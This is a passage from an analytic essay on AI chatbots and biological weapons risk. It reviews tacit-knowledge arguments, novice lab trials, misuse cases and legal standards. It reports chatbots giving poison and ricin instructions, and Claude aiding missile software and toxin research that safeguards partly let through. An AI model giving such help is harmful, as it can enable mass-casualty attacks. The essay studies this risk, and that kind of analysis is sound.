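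The cult's failures had several causes, although people often cite them as proof that practical skill is the barrier. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo, but the strain was one used in animal vaccines, which does not cause the disease. If the cult didn't know this, it lacked explicit knowledge that any specialist could have supplied. If it knew but couldn't get another strain, the obstacle was access to the material. Neither explanation involves a lack of practical skill. Sandbrink describes better evidence of that, which is that the lead scientist failed at a laboratory step even though he had the protocols.

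Ben Ouagrham-Gormley puts much of the blame on how such groups are managed and organised. In a 2012 article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, she argues that these problems held back small programmes such as Aum's in the same way as large ones. Secrecy made the problems worse, because people who must hide their work from each other can't easily learn from each other. She also lists Aum among the programmes in which the threat of an inspection or police raid could lead people to stop work, move equipment or destroy their stocks.

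A chatbot might have caught some of the cult's factual mistakes and reduced the number of people who had to share the secret, but it couldn't have supplied a dangerous strain or kept the police away. Aum's record is reassuring because it shows how hard biological weapons were for a rich and determined group, but it doesn't show how much of that difficulty would remain for a similar group with a good model.

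### What kind of skill is missing

Sandbrink's three kinds of tacit knowledge help sort these obstacles. A model can plausibly supply the weak kind, the usually unwritten tricks, if they appear in its training text or can be inferred from it. Somatic knowledge is physical, so how much of an obstacle it is depends on how much practice a person needs. Communal knowledge, which belongs to a team, is the hardest to judge. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds that no single member fully has it and that it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. A model has been trained on the work of many specialists, but it hasn't worked with them on the particular project, and a beginner may not know which of their skills the project requires.

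Before today's AI chatbots, Revill and Jefferson (2014) argued that information and communications technology had already partly eroded the barrier posed by tacit knowledge. Video, for example, lets anyone watch an expert's hands without being in the same room. Chatbots could therefore lower only the part of the barrier that remained after the web.

### Whether words are enough

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They identify "elements of success" in technical projects, such as getting materials and carrying out procedures, and say that a model can describe these in words. Their precedent is the Norwegian ultranationalist Anders Breivik, who had no formal expertise but made the explosives for his 2011 bombing. They also questioned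 three models from 2024 and report that the models gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA.

Breivik's bomb is good evidence that a determined amateur can master difficult chemistry alone. It is weaker evidence about biology, because chemicals lack the unpredictability of living things that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley emphasises. Breivik's manifesto advocated biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he obtained anthrax bacteria or the ability to produce them. There is also no sign that he seriously tried, so his case doesn't show that he would have failed.

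The conversations with models have a different limitation, which is that no novice tried to follow the guidance. Brent and McKelvey judged it as text and concluded that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. But a conversation can't show what happens when the user misreads a step or the result looks wrong.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that most tacit knowledge cannot be captured in written tips, and that even perfect instructions convey only explicit knowledge. She adds that producing a biological agent is only the first stage of making a weapon, and each later stage needs other skills. Her strictest claim is that no one person can have all the kinds of tacit knowledge needed to repeat or adapt past work. If she is right, a lone novice should almost never succeed at demanding laboratory work without a mentor, a prediction researchers can test.

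Despite the title of SecureBio's reply, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) accept that some expert judgment takes years to develop and is a real obstacle for novices. They object to treating this judgment and basic technique as a single barrier. In their view, a person can learn the manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They say the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

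Much of their evidence for quick learning comes from people who had teachers. They cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American universities awarded in 2022, and the about 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering organisms. Those figures show that laboratory skills are common, but not that someone working in secret would learn them quickly. Their most important claim, about the simplest route, is hard for outsiders to check because the details that would support it are too dangerous to publish.

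### A pilot at Los Alamos

Several small experiments have put novices in a laboratory. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never done such work tried a harmless three-day procedure with bacteria. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model.

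On the first attempt, one person in the internet group and three in the ChatGPT group completed all three days. After a second attempt, the totals were three and four. The researchers found the intended product in two samples from the internet group and three from the ChatGPT group. Because the groups differed by only one person in both the final totals and the sample tests, and experts had helped participants who got stuck, we can't tell from the pilot whether the model made a difference. Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot was too small to determine this.

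In early sessions, the researchers watched volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This confused the volunteers, though an expert would have ignored it. Switching to o1 seemed to solve the problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend using a task that almost nobody in the internet group could complete, since a model can't add much if people succeed without it. The next trial used such a task, but it had the opposite problem of being too hard.

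### Eight weeks with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe their trial as the largest and longest of its kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people from the Boston area attended up to 39 four-hour sessions in the research group Active Site's laboratory. Most were undergraduates, about half of them in biological subjects, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

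After four hours of training in using AI models, participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 had only the internet, while the other group of 77 also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, which screen out dangerous requests. The internet-only group's devices blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results.

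Together, the tasks imitated the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and the steps were disconnected. Participants were told only the goal of each task. They had to find a method, choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work without human guidance. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

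Hong and colleagues decided beforehand to judge the models mainly by how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Five of the 76 people with only the internet completed them, as did four of the 77 with models. The table also gives results for each task. Some of its percentages are calculated from the differences and ratios they report.

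| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measuring out small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

Neither side of the argument about tacit knowledge predicted this pattern well. More than half of the internet group learned to keep cells alive without a mentor, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn the skill from a mentor. This result counts against the strict version of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument and fits SecureBio's view that people can learn basic skills within weeks. But more than nine in ten people in both groups failed to complete the core tasks, even with eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and,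 for half of them, some of the best models of the time.

By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* found that models from the same period made novices more than three times as likely to answer correctly on screen-based work.

### What nine successes cannot rule out

It would be easy to conclude from "four against five" that models made no difference, but nine successes are too few to show that. The usual way to compare the groups is the risk ratio, the success rate with models divided by the rate without them:

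(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 5.2% ÷ 6.6% ≈ 0.79

Taken literally, the result means that access to models reduced the chance of success by about a fifth, but if two more people with models had succeeded, it would have been an increase of about a fifth (a ratio of 1.18).

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is roughly the range of true ratios that fit the result reasonably well. If 66 in every 1,000 novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone, as in the trial, then anywhere from 16 to about 172 could complete them with models. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold or tenfold improvement from these models for users like these. It can't rule out a doubling, or a large drop caused by bad advice.

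The trial was so imprecise because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. If the true success rate without models was as low as the internet group's, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

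Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and people's ability. They estimated that access to AI models made success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They put the probability of any improvement at about 86%. This analysis is more informative than the count of nine, but they chose it after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the test they had planned.

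The 1.42 figure is also for a single task, and small gains can multiply over several. If a model made each of three independent tasks 1.42 times as likely to succeed, completing all three would be about 2.9 times as likely (1.42³). But for the three core tasks, the estimate from the combined analysis was 1.32, with a range of 0.69 to 2.35. One likely reason is that models didn't improve the success rate for assembling DNA, so gains on the other tasks had less effect on the whole sequence.

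### Progress short of the finish

Models seem to have helped people get further even on tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and counted how many people in each group reached each step. The group with models was ahead on 21 of the 22. For each task, the estimated probability that models helped people advance was between 81% and 96%.

The result of 21 out of 22 is less decisive than it sounds because the steps aren't independent. Anyone who reaches the fourth step has also passed the first three, so if a model only encouraged more people to start, the group using it could stay ahead at every later step. Getting more people to start would still matter, because someone who would have given up at the first unfamiliar list of materials might finish if they had more than eight weeks.

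The clearest gain was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks. With four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, at least one result would appear significant by chance about 19% of the time even if models had no effect.

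Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any other resource, including any single model. This makes sense if part of the difficulty lies in using the hands and eyes, because a video can show how steady a hand should be or what healthy cells look like. It also suggests that the web had already made some of this skill easier to acquire before AI models. But the comparison slightly disadvantages the models, since people who used several could divide their favorable ratings among them. Participants spent more time with models than with any single website.

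Confidence in the models fell among the people who used them and rose among those who didn't have them. Heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded a photograph, although one could have helped a model identify problems. According to George Mason University (2024), Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued that AI doesn't remove the need for expertise because new tools require new expertise. The trial gives her argument some support, but people may acquire that expertise quickly as they get used to chatbots.

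The laboratory conditions make the danger look larger in some ways and smaller in others. Participants didn't have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory, hide from the police or join the steps into one project, all of which an attacker would have to do. But they worked half-days for eight weeks, and an attacker might have years, some relevant training or more skill with models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The AI industry's Frontier Model Forum helped pay for the trial, but the researchers registered their plan in advance and say the funders had no authority over the design.

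### Poor hands or poor advice

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND weakened the most natural interpretation of the trial, which was that novices had good information but lacked the skill to use it. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models for the DNA task. Before doing any work by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable method, which they could do entirely at a computer.

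Sixty people in the group with models requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, and only 12 went on to succeed, so nearly all of the failures appeared to happen during the lab work. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces, including some wrong ones. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more had the right pieces but the wrong method, which left only 29 whose choices could have worked.

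The success rate for the practical work was therefore 12 out of 29, or 41%, instead of 12 out of 56, or 21%. The 48 failures also look different:

| Where the attempt went wrong | Original count | After the reanalysis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices made at a computer | 4 | 31 |
| Practical work, after workable choices | 44 | 17 |

On the first count, 92% of the failures came after the paper choices, compared with only 35% on the second. The models had often given incorrect advice about those choices, so the apparent lack of manual skill was partly a lack of correct information.

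The 41% is probably too high an estimate for the whole group. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, and that some of those who chose wrongly would have failed anyway. Bad advice from models can't fully explain the failures, because the internet group did about equally well at this task without using models. The choices were hard for novices, and the models of mid-2025 didn't make them easier.

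This matters for forecasts because a better model can fix explicit mistakes. If all 60 people had made workable choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32% of the whole group with models, compared with 18% of the internet group. The estimate is generous and covers a single task, but it shows how a model could add to the risk without improving anyone's manual skill.

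The reanalysis also counts against Brent and McKelvey's claim that models from 2024 could already guide people accurately through comparable work. Models released a year later made serious mistakes when novices asked the questions. Experts may well get better advice from the same models, because they ask clearer questions.

### Newer models without a new trial

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the team found and handle poorly written questions much better, so they think future trials could find a larger benefit. That prediction is reasonable because those mistakes did stop people from succeeding, but it isn't a measurement of what novices can do with the new models.

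Checking whether a model now gives the right answer at a known point of failure tests only its advice. In a laboratory, the user would still have to ask for that advice, believe it and act on it, and would then face problems that the 2025 participants never reached, where newer models may make different mistakes. Checking old errors also tends to favour a new model, because researchers look where the old one failed and don't yet know where the new one will fail.

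No wet-lab trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published. If 6.6% of the internet group succeeded again, researchers would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in the 2025 trial, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. They would need fewer if they chose harmless tasks that more novices can finish, or planned from the start to measure progress step by step. Either design could test whether better advice now helps novices get further in lab work, but not whether they could do everything else an attack would require.

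## Recorded cases of people using chatbots to plan harm

Volunteers in uplift trials don't want to hurt anyone, and researchers choose harmless tasks for them. Police files, press reports and AI companies' records cover some people the trials leave out, who may have meant harm and who chose their own goals and questions. But these cases have no comparison group, and little of the evidence has been tested in court.

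The weight of a claim about these cases depends on who makes it. Police, companies and unnamed sources make allegations. Prosecutors bring charges, which are accusations that a court has yet to decide. Only a court that has heard the evidence makes findings of fact, and no court is known to have found that a chatbot made a weapons attack possible.

### Questions a search engine could answer

On 1 January 2025 a rented Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, slightly injuring seven people. The driver, a US Army special-forces soldier named Matthew Livelsberger, had shot himself moments earlier. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. The sheriff knew of no earlier case in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. OpenAI said the chatbot had given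 Livelsberger information already available on the internet, along with warnings.

The driver died, so there was no trial to test either account. But search engines can answer questions like these well, and the driver, a soldier with years of special-forces service, was not a novice.

In May 2025 Guy Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. In a criminal complaint against another man, Daniel Park, federal agents alleged that Bartkus had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They accused Park of shipping Bartkus chemicals and staying at his home a few months before the attack. Park died in custody in June 2025, before he could be tried. If the allegations are true, the chemicals Park supplied may well have mattered more to the attack than the chatbot did.

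In February 2026 police in Seoul accused a woman of murdering two men with drugged drinks, and said she had asked ChatGPT beforehand whether such a mixture could kill. She reportedly denied meaning to kill them. The police had first accused her of the lesser crime of causing injury that led to death, and changed the accusation to murder after finding her questions. They used the chat record as evidence of what she knew and intended, and it can serve that purpose even if she could have learned the same thing elsewhere.

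### The ChatGPT conversations about poisons and pathogens

The Wall Street Journal described more detailed help in an investigation dated 25 July (CybersecAsia, *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions*, 2026). According to Pearl's *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (2026), the Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that the chatbot had given some of them instructions at a high-school level. Experts who later reviewed the conversations judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the Journal that most of the questions were about poisons.

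The Journal's sources included current and former employees of AI companies, and it attributed the experts' verdict to people it didn't name. Herald Corp adds that users asked how to spread pathogens through the air and how to make measles resist the vaccine. According to *WSJ*, a Romanian summary from Antena 3, one user got detailed instructions for making ricin and then said he intended to kill his parents. OpenAI suspended the accounts but didn't tell the authorities. It says it refers cases to the police when it sees a credible danger.

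None of these summaries mentions anyone who made a poison or a weapon from the answers. The experts, like Brent and McKelvey, were judging text, and a beginner may still fail with instructions that look easy to follow. However, the laboratory trial with 153 novices is only a partial guide, because it imitated virus production, and many poisons are much simpler to make. The ricin case also has a precedent, since members of the Minnesota tax-protest group learned to make ricin from a mail-order pamphlet more than 30 years ago. A chatbot that gives the same instructions isn't creating a new ability, though it may help more people use them.

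The "hundreds" are a rare but unreliable clue to how many people might try, the *N* in the formula for added harm. Some of the users may have been curious, writing fiction or testing the chatbot. Realitatea's *ChatGPT, în centrul unui scandal uriaș* reports that similar questions had gone to Claude, Gemini and Grok, and that the Journal couldn't tell whether the people asking were serious. If nine in ten of 500 such users were only curious, 50 would remain, and most of those might never act. But the count leaves out anyone OpenAI didn't detect and anyone who asked a model running on their own computer.

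The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* leaves open whether chatbots create new risks or only make public information easier to find. Pearl leans towards the second answer, at least for now. He cites a New York Times report that members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. He thinks a good book on motocross would probably have helped them too. That is plausible for motorcycles, which people have written about at length, but the example is weak evidence about harder problems that no manual covers.

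### Engineers with a failed rocket

Chatbots have also given more advanced technical help, mostly to people who were already skilled. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One involved a group in northern Yemen developing guided rockets and missiles. Anthropic doesn't name the group, but Volz writes in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that the context points to the Iran-backed Houthi militia.

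The group used Claude in place of human software engineers, running several copies at once. One wrote guidance software, another did research and a third checked the code. Anthropic says its safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. After the group's rocket test apparently failed, its members returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

Amodei and Sandbrink worried about this kind of help, in which a model diagnoses a failure that its user can't explain. But these users already had expertise and hardware, and Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Anthropic also saw only part of the programme, so it can't tell whether Claude's diagnosis was right or how long the group would have needed without it.

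### Five biological cases

Anthropic describes five biological cases in the same document. The users appear to have been working scientists, and the company withholds their names, institutions and countries.

| Subject of the research | What Claude did, by Anthropic's account | What the safeguards did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altering chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Later edited write-ups of the research | Blocked help with the original grant application |
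| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with study design, data analysis and editing over several weeks | Confined the researcher to weaker models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Let the work through |
| Venom components, with painkillers among the stated goals | Helped build a catalogue and a system for designing new molecules | Let most of the work through |
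| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with several projects and co-wrote progress reports | Let most of the work through |

In the bird-flu case, Anthropic describes the help as mainly clerical and thinks a stronger model would have added much more. In the orthopoxvirus case, a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, supplied the central hypothesis and experimental design for a grant application as well as the prose. A search engine can't do that, though a colleague could, and much work remains between finishing a grant application and completing an experiment.

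The purpose of the research is the hardest thing to establish, because the same experiments can serve a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic says it is not claiming that the scientists intended harm. The chikungunya project worried the company partly because the work was to take place at a military research institute. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat-intelligence team, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether that research "was meant to be weaponised".

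The researchers' secrecy is weaker evidence than it first appears. They hid where they were, but Anthropic doesn't offer its service in their regions, so a cancer researcher there would have had to do the same to use it. The fifth researcher's request to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports is harder to explain this way. The researcher may have had something sinister to hide, or may have been following a national programme's ordinary confidentiality rules. Even a full interview might not settle the matter. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

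Anthropic says the cases show dual-use research associated with "state actors of concern", and it doesn't take them as a sign of an imminent biological threat made worse by Claude. Some outsiders drew firmer conclusions, including Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the document before its release. He told Volz that it contained "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI, but Anthropic's evidence doesn't establish that the users were weapons developers.

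The five cases are also not a fair sample, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones it had found. When it searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic withheld identifying details, partly to protect people who may be innocent, so other researchers can't check its judgment of any single case.

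### Why trained researchers change the argument

The public argument and the laboratory trials are mostly about novices. Neither that argument nor the novices' low success rate in the wet lab has much bearing on the risk from a virologist who already has a laboratory, trained staff and samples of the virus. Such a person also has most of the tacit knowledge that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the main barrier.

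However, experts could also do much of the work without a model. The right baseline for them is everything they already use, including colleagues, assistants and the specialist literature as well as the web. A model may save them time without making anything newly possible. If a grant application normally takes a month to write and the research takes another three years, writing it instantly would shorten the project by less than 3%. The saving would be much larger if the model also kept the team from spending a year on an experiment that was never going to work.

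In the formula, a model that helps experts affects fewer people than one that helps novices, but each expert starts with a higher chance of success and may be able to make something more harmful. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes raising the ceiling of harm in this way from lowering the barriers to it. The five cases are some evidence that researchers in sensitive fields want this kind of help, but they are not evidence that such help has raised the ceiling.

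They also show a gap in the safeguards. Anthropic built its safety classifier mainly to stop novices from getting information about known biological weapons, so by design it let through most of the work on venoms and toxins. An expert designing a new molecule may never ask for anything on a list of known weapons, and blocking all such work would also block drug research. A company could do well on every test involving novices and still know little about how experts use its model.

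### What would have happened without the model

All these cases share what is often called the counterfactual problem. A chat log can show that someone asked a question and got an answer, but not that they would have failed without it. Bartkus might have found the same information in a book, and the engineers in Yemen might have found the fault themselves a week later.

The number of recorded cases can also mislead people because it can rise as chatbots become more popular, even if chatbots have no effect on attacks. Suppose that 100 people a year carry out attacks, and that chatbots influence none of them. If 20% of people use chatbots for practical questions one year and 60% do so three years later, police will find chat logs in 20 attacks the first year and 60 in the later one. News reports could accurately say that AI-linked attacks had tripled, although the total number of attacks had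 stayed the same.

Investigators recovered online instructions after at least 30 bombings between 1985 and 1996, which raised the same problem. Chat logs record far more: when someone asked, what they already knew, which answers confused them and, sometimes, what they did next. In the Yemen case, Anthropic could follow the sequence from a failed test to a request for a diagnosis, which an ATF investigator could not have reconstructed from a downloaded text.

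Investigators could better judge how much a model helped a suspect by giving the questions from the chat log to people with similar training and only a search engine, then counting how many found equally good answers in the same time. For dangerous subjects, experts with security clearance would have to run the test in private or use a harmless problem of similar difficulty. If nearly everyone succeeded, the model had probably saved the suspect only a few hours. If nobody succeeded after several days, that would be real evidence that the model had supplied something the web did not. No such study of a real case appears to have been published.

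The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that four popular chatbots had given the office's investigators feasible attack plans within hours. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, Anthropic objected that the office had not set a baseline for what people could do without a model.

OpenAI banned an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025. About eight months later, police allege, the 18-year-old killed eight people in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company's systems scan for misuse, including the possible furthering of violence. The ban raises a serious question about when a company should call the police. But it is weak evidence about whether chatbots make attackers more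 capable, because a person can reveal violent thoughts to a chatbot without learning anything from it, and a mass shooting takes little technical knowledge.

Chat logs are also incomplete. Companies hold most of them and decide which to describe. Someone who runs an open-weight model privately may leave no record with any company, so the most careful users are probably the hardest to detect. In the chikungunya case, the platform's developers began sending sensitive requests to other companies' models, so Anthropic could see only part of what its former users were doing.

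### A case that would show a difference in kind

A convincing case of a chatbot enabling a novice would have to rule out other explanations for the person's success. The person would have little relevant training and no expert helper, and would have got stuck after trying books and the web. It would be clear from the chat log that the model got them past that point with help that similar people couldn't find by searching. They would then have to carry out the work successfully, since a plan alone doesn't overcome the practical obstacles. Independent experts would need to see enough of the record to confirm all this.

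For experts, the case would instead involve a weapon that their team had been unable to make. The model would have to contribute something that neither they nor their usual colleagues could have supplied, not just speed up paperwork.

Nobody has publicly documented either kind of case for a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The user who asked about ricin may have been a novice, but there is no public account of what he did afterwards. The help that scientists got in the five biological cases ranged from editing to experimental design, but there is no evidence that it led to a weapon or to a result they couldn't have reached by themselves. The engineers in Yemen came closest to a complete sequence of advice and action, but they were experts, and their rocket apparently failed.

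Hacking offers better evidence, because the model can do the work itself without a laboratory. Anthropic claims that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and says lone operators have run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In one theft of access credentials from more than 40 organisations, AI agents did nearly all of the work in about 34 hours, which no book or search engine has ever done. But the suspected thieves belonged to an established criminal network, and Anthropic's claim about what such campaigns used to require is its own estimate. The case is evidence that AI can take over more of the work than earlier tools could, but it doesn't show the same for biology, where someone still has to handle the materials.

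The lack of a documented biological case is mildly reassuring, since a successful mass attack would be hard to miss. Failed or abandoned attempts are much more likely to go unnoticed, as al-Qaeda's programme did before the invasion of Afghanistan. Until September 2026, as far as Anthropic knew, no private company had publicly shared evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The lack of earlier reports is therefore weak evidence about how often people had tried.

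## Whether a model may be restricted where a library may not

Governments and companies have to decide what a chatbot may tell its users without knowing how many people have tried to make a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. American librarians settled a similar question long ago, mostly in the reader's favour. People who want stricter rules for models than for libraries usually point to the scale of the possible harm. They can also argue that a company can control a model in ways nobody can control a book.

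### A frequent small harm and a rare large one

The table applies the formula for added harm (attempts × increase in the chance of success × harm per success) to two cases, using invented numbers.

| | Frequent small harm | Rare large harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People who try in a year | 2,000 | 5 |
| Chance of success with the web | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance of success with a model | 12% | 0.02% |
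| Average deaths per success | 0.5 | 1,000,000 |
| Added deaths per year | 20 | 500 |

In the frequent case, the model causes 40 more successful attacks a year, and the police would probably notice. In the rare case, it causes one more every 2,000 years on average, but the expected death toll is 25 times as high. The chance of an extra attack within 50 years would be only about 2.5%, so a long peaceful record would be almost no evidence that the model was safe.

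This result depends heavily on the assumption that each epidemic kills a million people. If each killed 40,000, the two cases would be equal, and if each killed 1,000, the rare case would add only half a death a year. A tenfold change in any input changes the total tenfold, but estimates of an epidemic's death toll can easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

The increase in an attack's chance of success is also very uncertain, and no trial could measure it directly. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group. They have to test easier tasks instead and use the results to estimate the increase for a real attack.

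### Forecasts of an epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters for such estimates. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that language models had gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The forecasts were for 2028, according to the institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

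If the estimates are right, the extra 1.2 percentage points mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, because the estimates only cover epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. But they are opinions about an event with no close precedent, and it will take a long time to correct them from experience.

Chatbots may not account for all of the increase, either. A world in which models match the best virologists would probably also have better biological design tools and more automated laboratories, and the experts may have had those in mind. They may also have expected too much from success on a written test. Models have outscored most individual specialists on the Virology Capabilities Test, but in the 2025 laboratory trial, people using some of the best models still mostly failed.

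That trial let the Forecasting Research Institute check forecasts against a result. Its paper *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters, generalists with a strong record of prediction, predicted the trial's results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their forecasts of a large outbreak in 2028. Their answers also converged, but they had seen one another's forecasts by then, so the agreement is weak evidence that they were right.

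The participants also predicted that if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. If every would-be attacker were a novice held back only by laboratory skill, the risk should rise fivefold too. They predicted a smaller rise, probably because they expected other obstacles to remain or thought that much of the risk came from people who weren't novices.

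*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert opinion to convert test results into an estimate of the risk of attack. It assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza and also helps significantly with planning. The annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to about 10,000 expected deaths a year. In another version, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, the risk rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, with 12,000 additional expected deaths.

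Dividing the deaths by the increase in risk gives an average of roughly 1.4 to 2 million deaths per epidemic, so the totals also depend heavily on severity. The laboratory trial did not find a 10-point gain, though its margin of error was just wide enough to include one on the three core tasks. Completing those tasks is not enough to make a pathogen.

### When an imagined harm is large enough

One objection to this arithmetic is that a large enough imagined harm can justify anything. Suppose someone claims that a model raises each of five attackers' chances of killing all eight billion people by one in a billion. The formula gives 40 expected deaths a year, twice the toll of the frequent small harm. Nobody can prove that a microbiology textbook has no such effect, so the same reasoning would justify removing books like it from libraries. It could also count against restricting the model,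 since the restriction might have a one-in-a-billion chance of delaying a vaccine that would have saved everyone.

The objection is good when the only support for a probability is that nobody can rule it out. It is weaker against a forecast of 1.5%, for which the experts had some reasons. The death toll has precedent, since natural pandemics have killed millions of people, but how much a chatbot would contribute is speculative. Peppin and colleagues noted that biological risk was on the agenda of international AI summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, and argued that a concern that attracts so much attention and money deserves scientific scrutiny.

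Judge Warren's "disparity of risk" argument in the hydrogen bomb case has the same weakness. He compared the harm of restricting the press with the harm of a nuclear war. On its own, that comparison would favour the government in almost any dispute over nuclear information, because it leaves out how likely the publication is to cause one.

### What American law asks about instructions

The American law on bomb-making instructions depends less on the size of the harm than on what the person sharing the information intends or knows. Senator Feinstein's proposal became law in 1999 as section 842(p) of title 18 of the United States Code. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) notes that it passed with little comment, as part of a bill for the relief of a single company, Kerr-McGee. It covers instructions for making or using explosives, other destructive devices and weapons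 of mass destruction, including biological ones. There are two offences:

- Intent: someone teaches or distributes the information and wants people to use it for a federal crime of violence.
- Knowledge: someone gives the information to a particular person, knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime.

Either can bring up to 20 years in prison, and the law applies to companies as well as individuals.

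Feinstein had assured the Senate that encyclopaedias were not her target, and these tests protect them. An encyclopaedia and an underground manual could print the same paragraph, but a publisher would break the law only if it wanted to help criminals or knew what a particular buyer was planning. Being able to foresee that some reader would misuse the information isn't enough.

The US Department of Justice had proposed similar wording in its 1997 study, after working out what the First Amendment, which limits government restrictions on speech, allowed. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, a state may punish someone for advocating crime only if the speech is meant to produce imminent lawless action and likely to do so. The department thought a general ban on manuals because of what they advocate would almost certainly fail this test.

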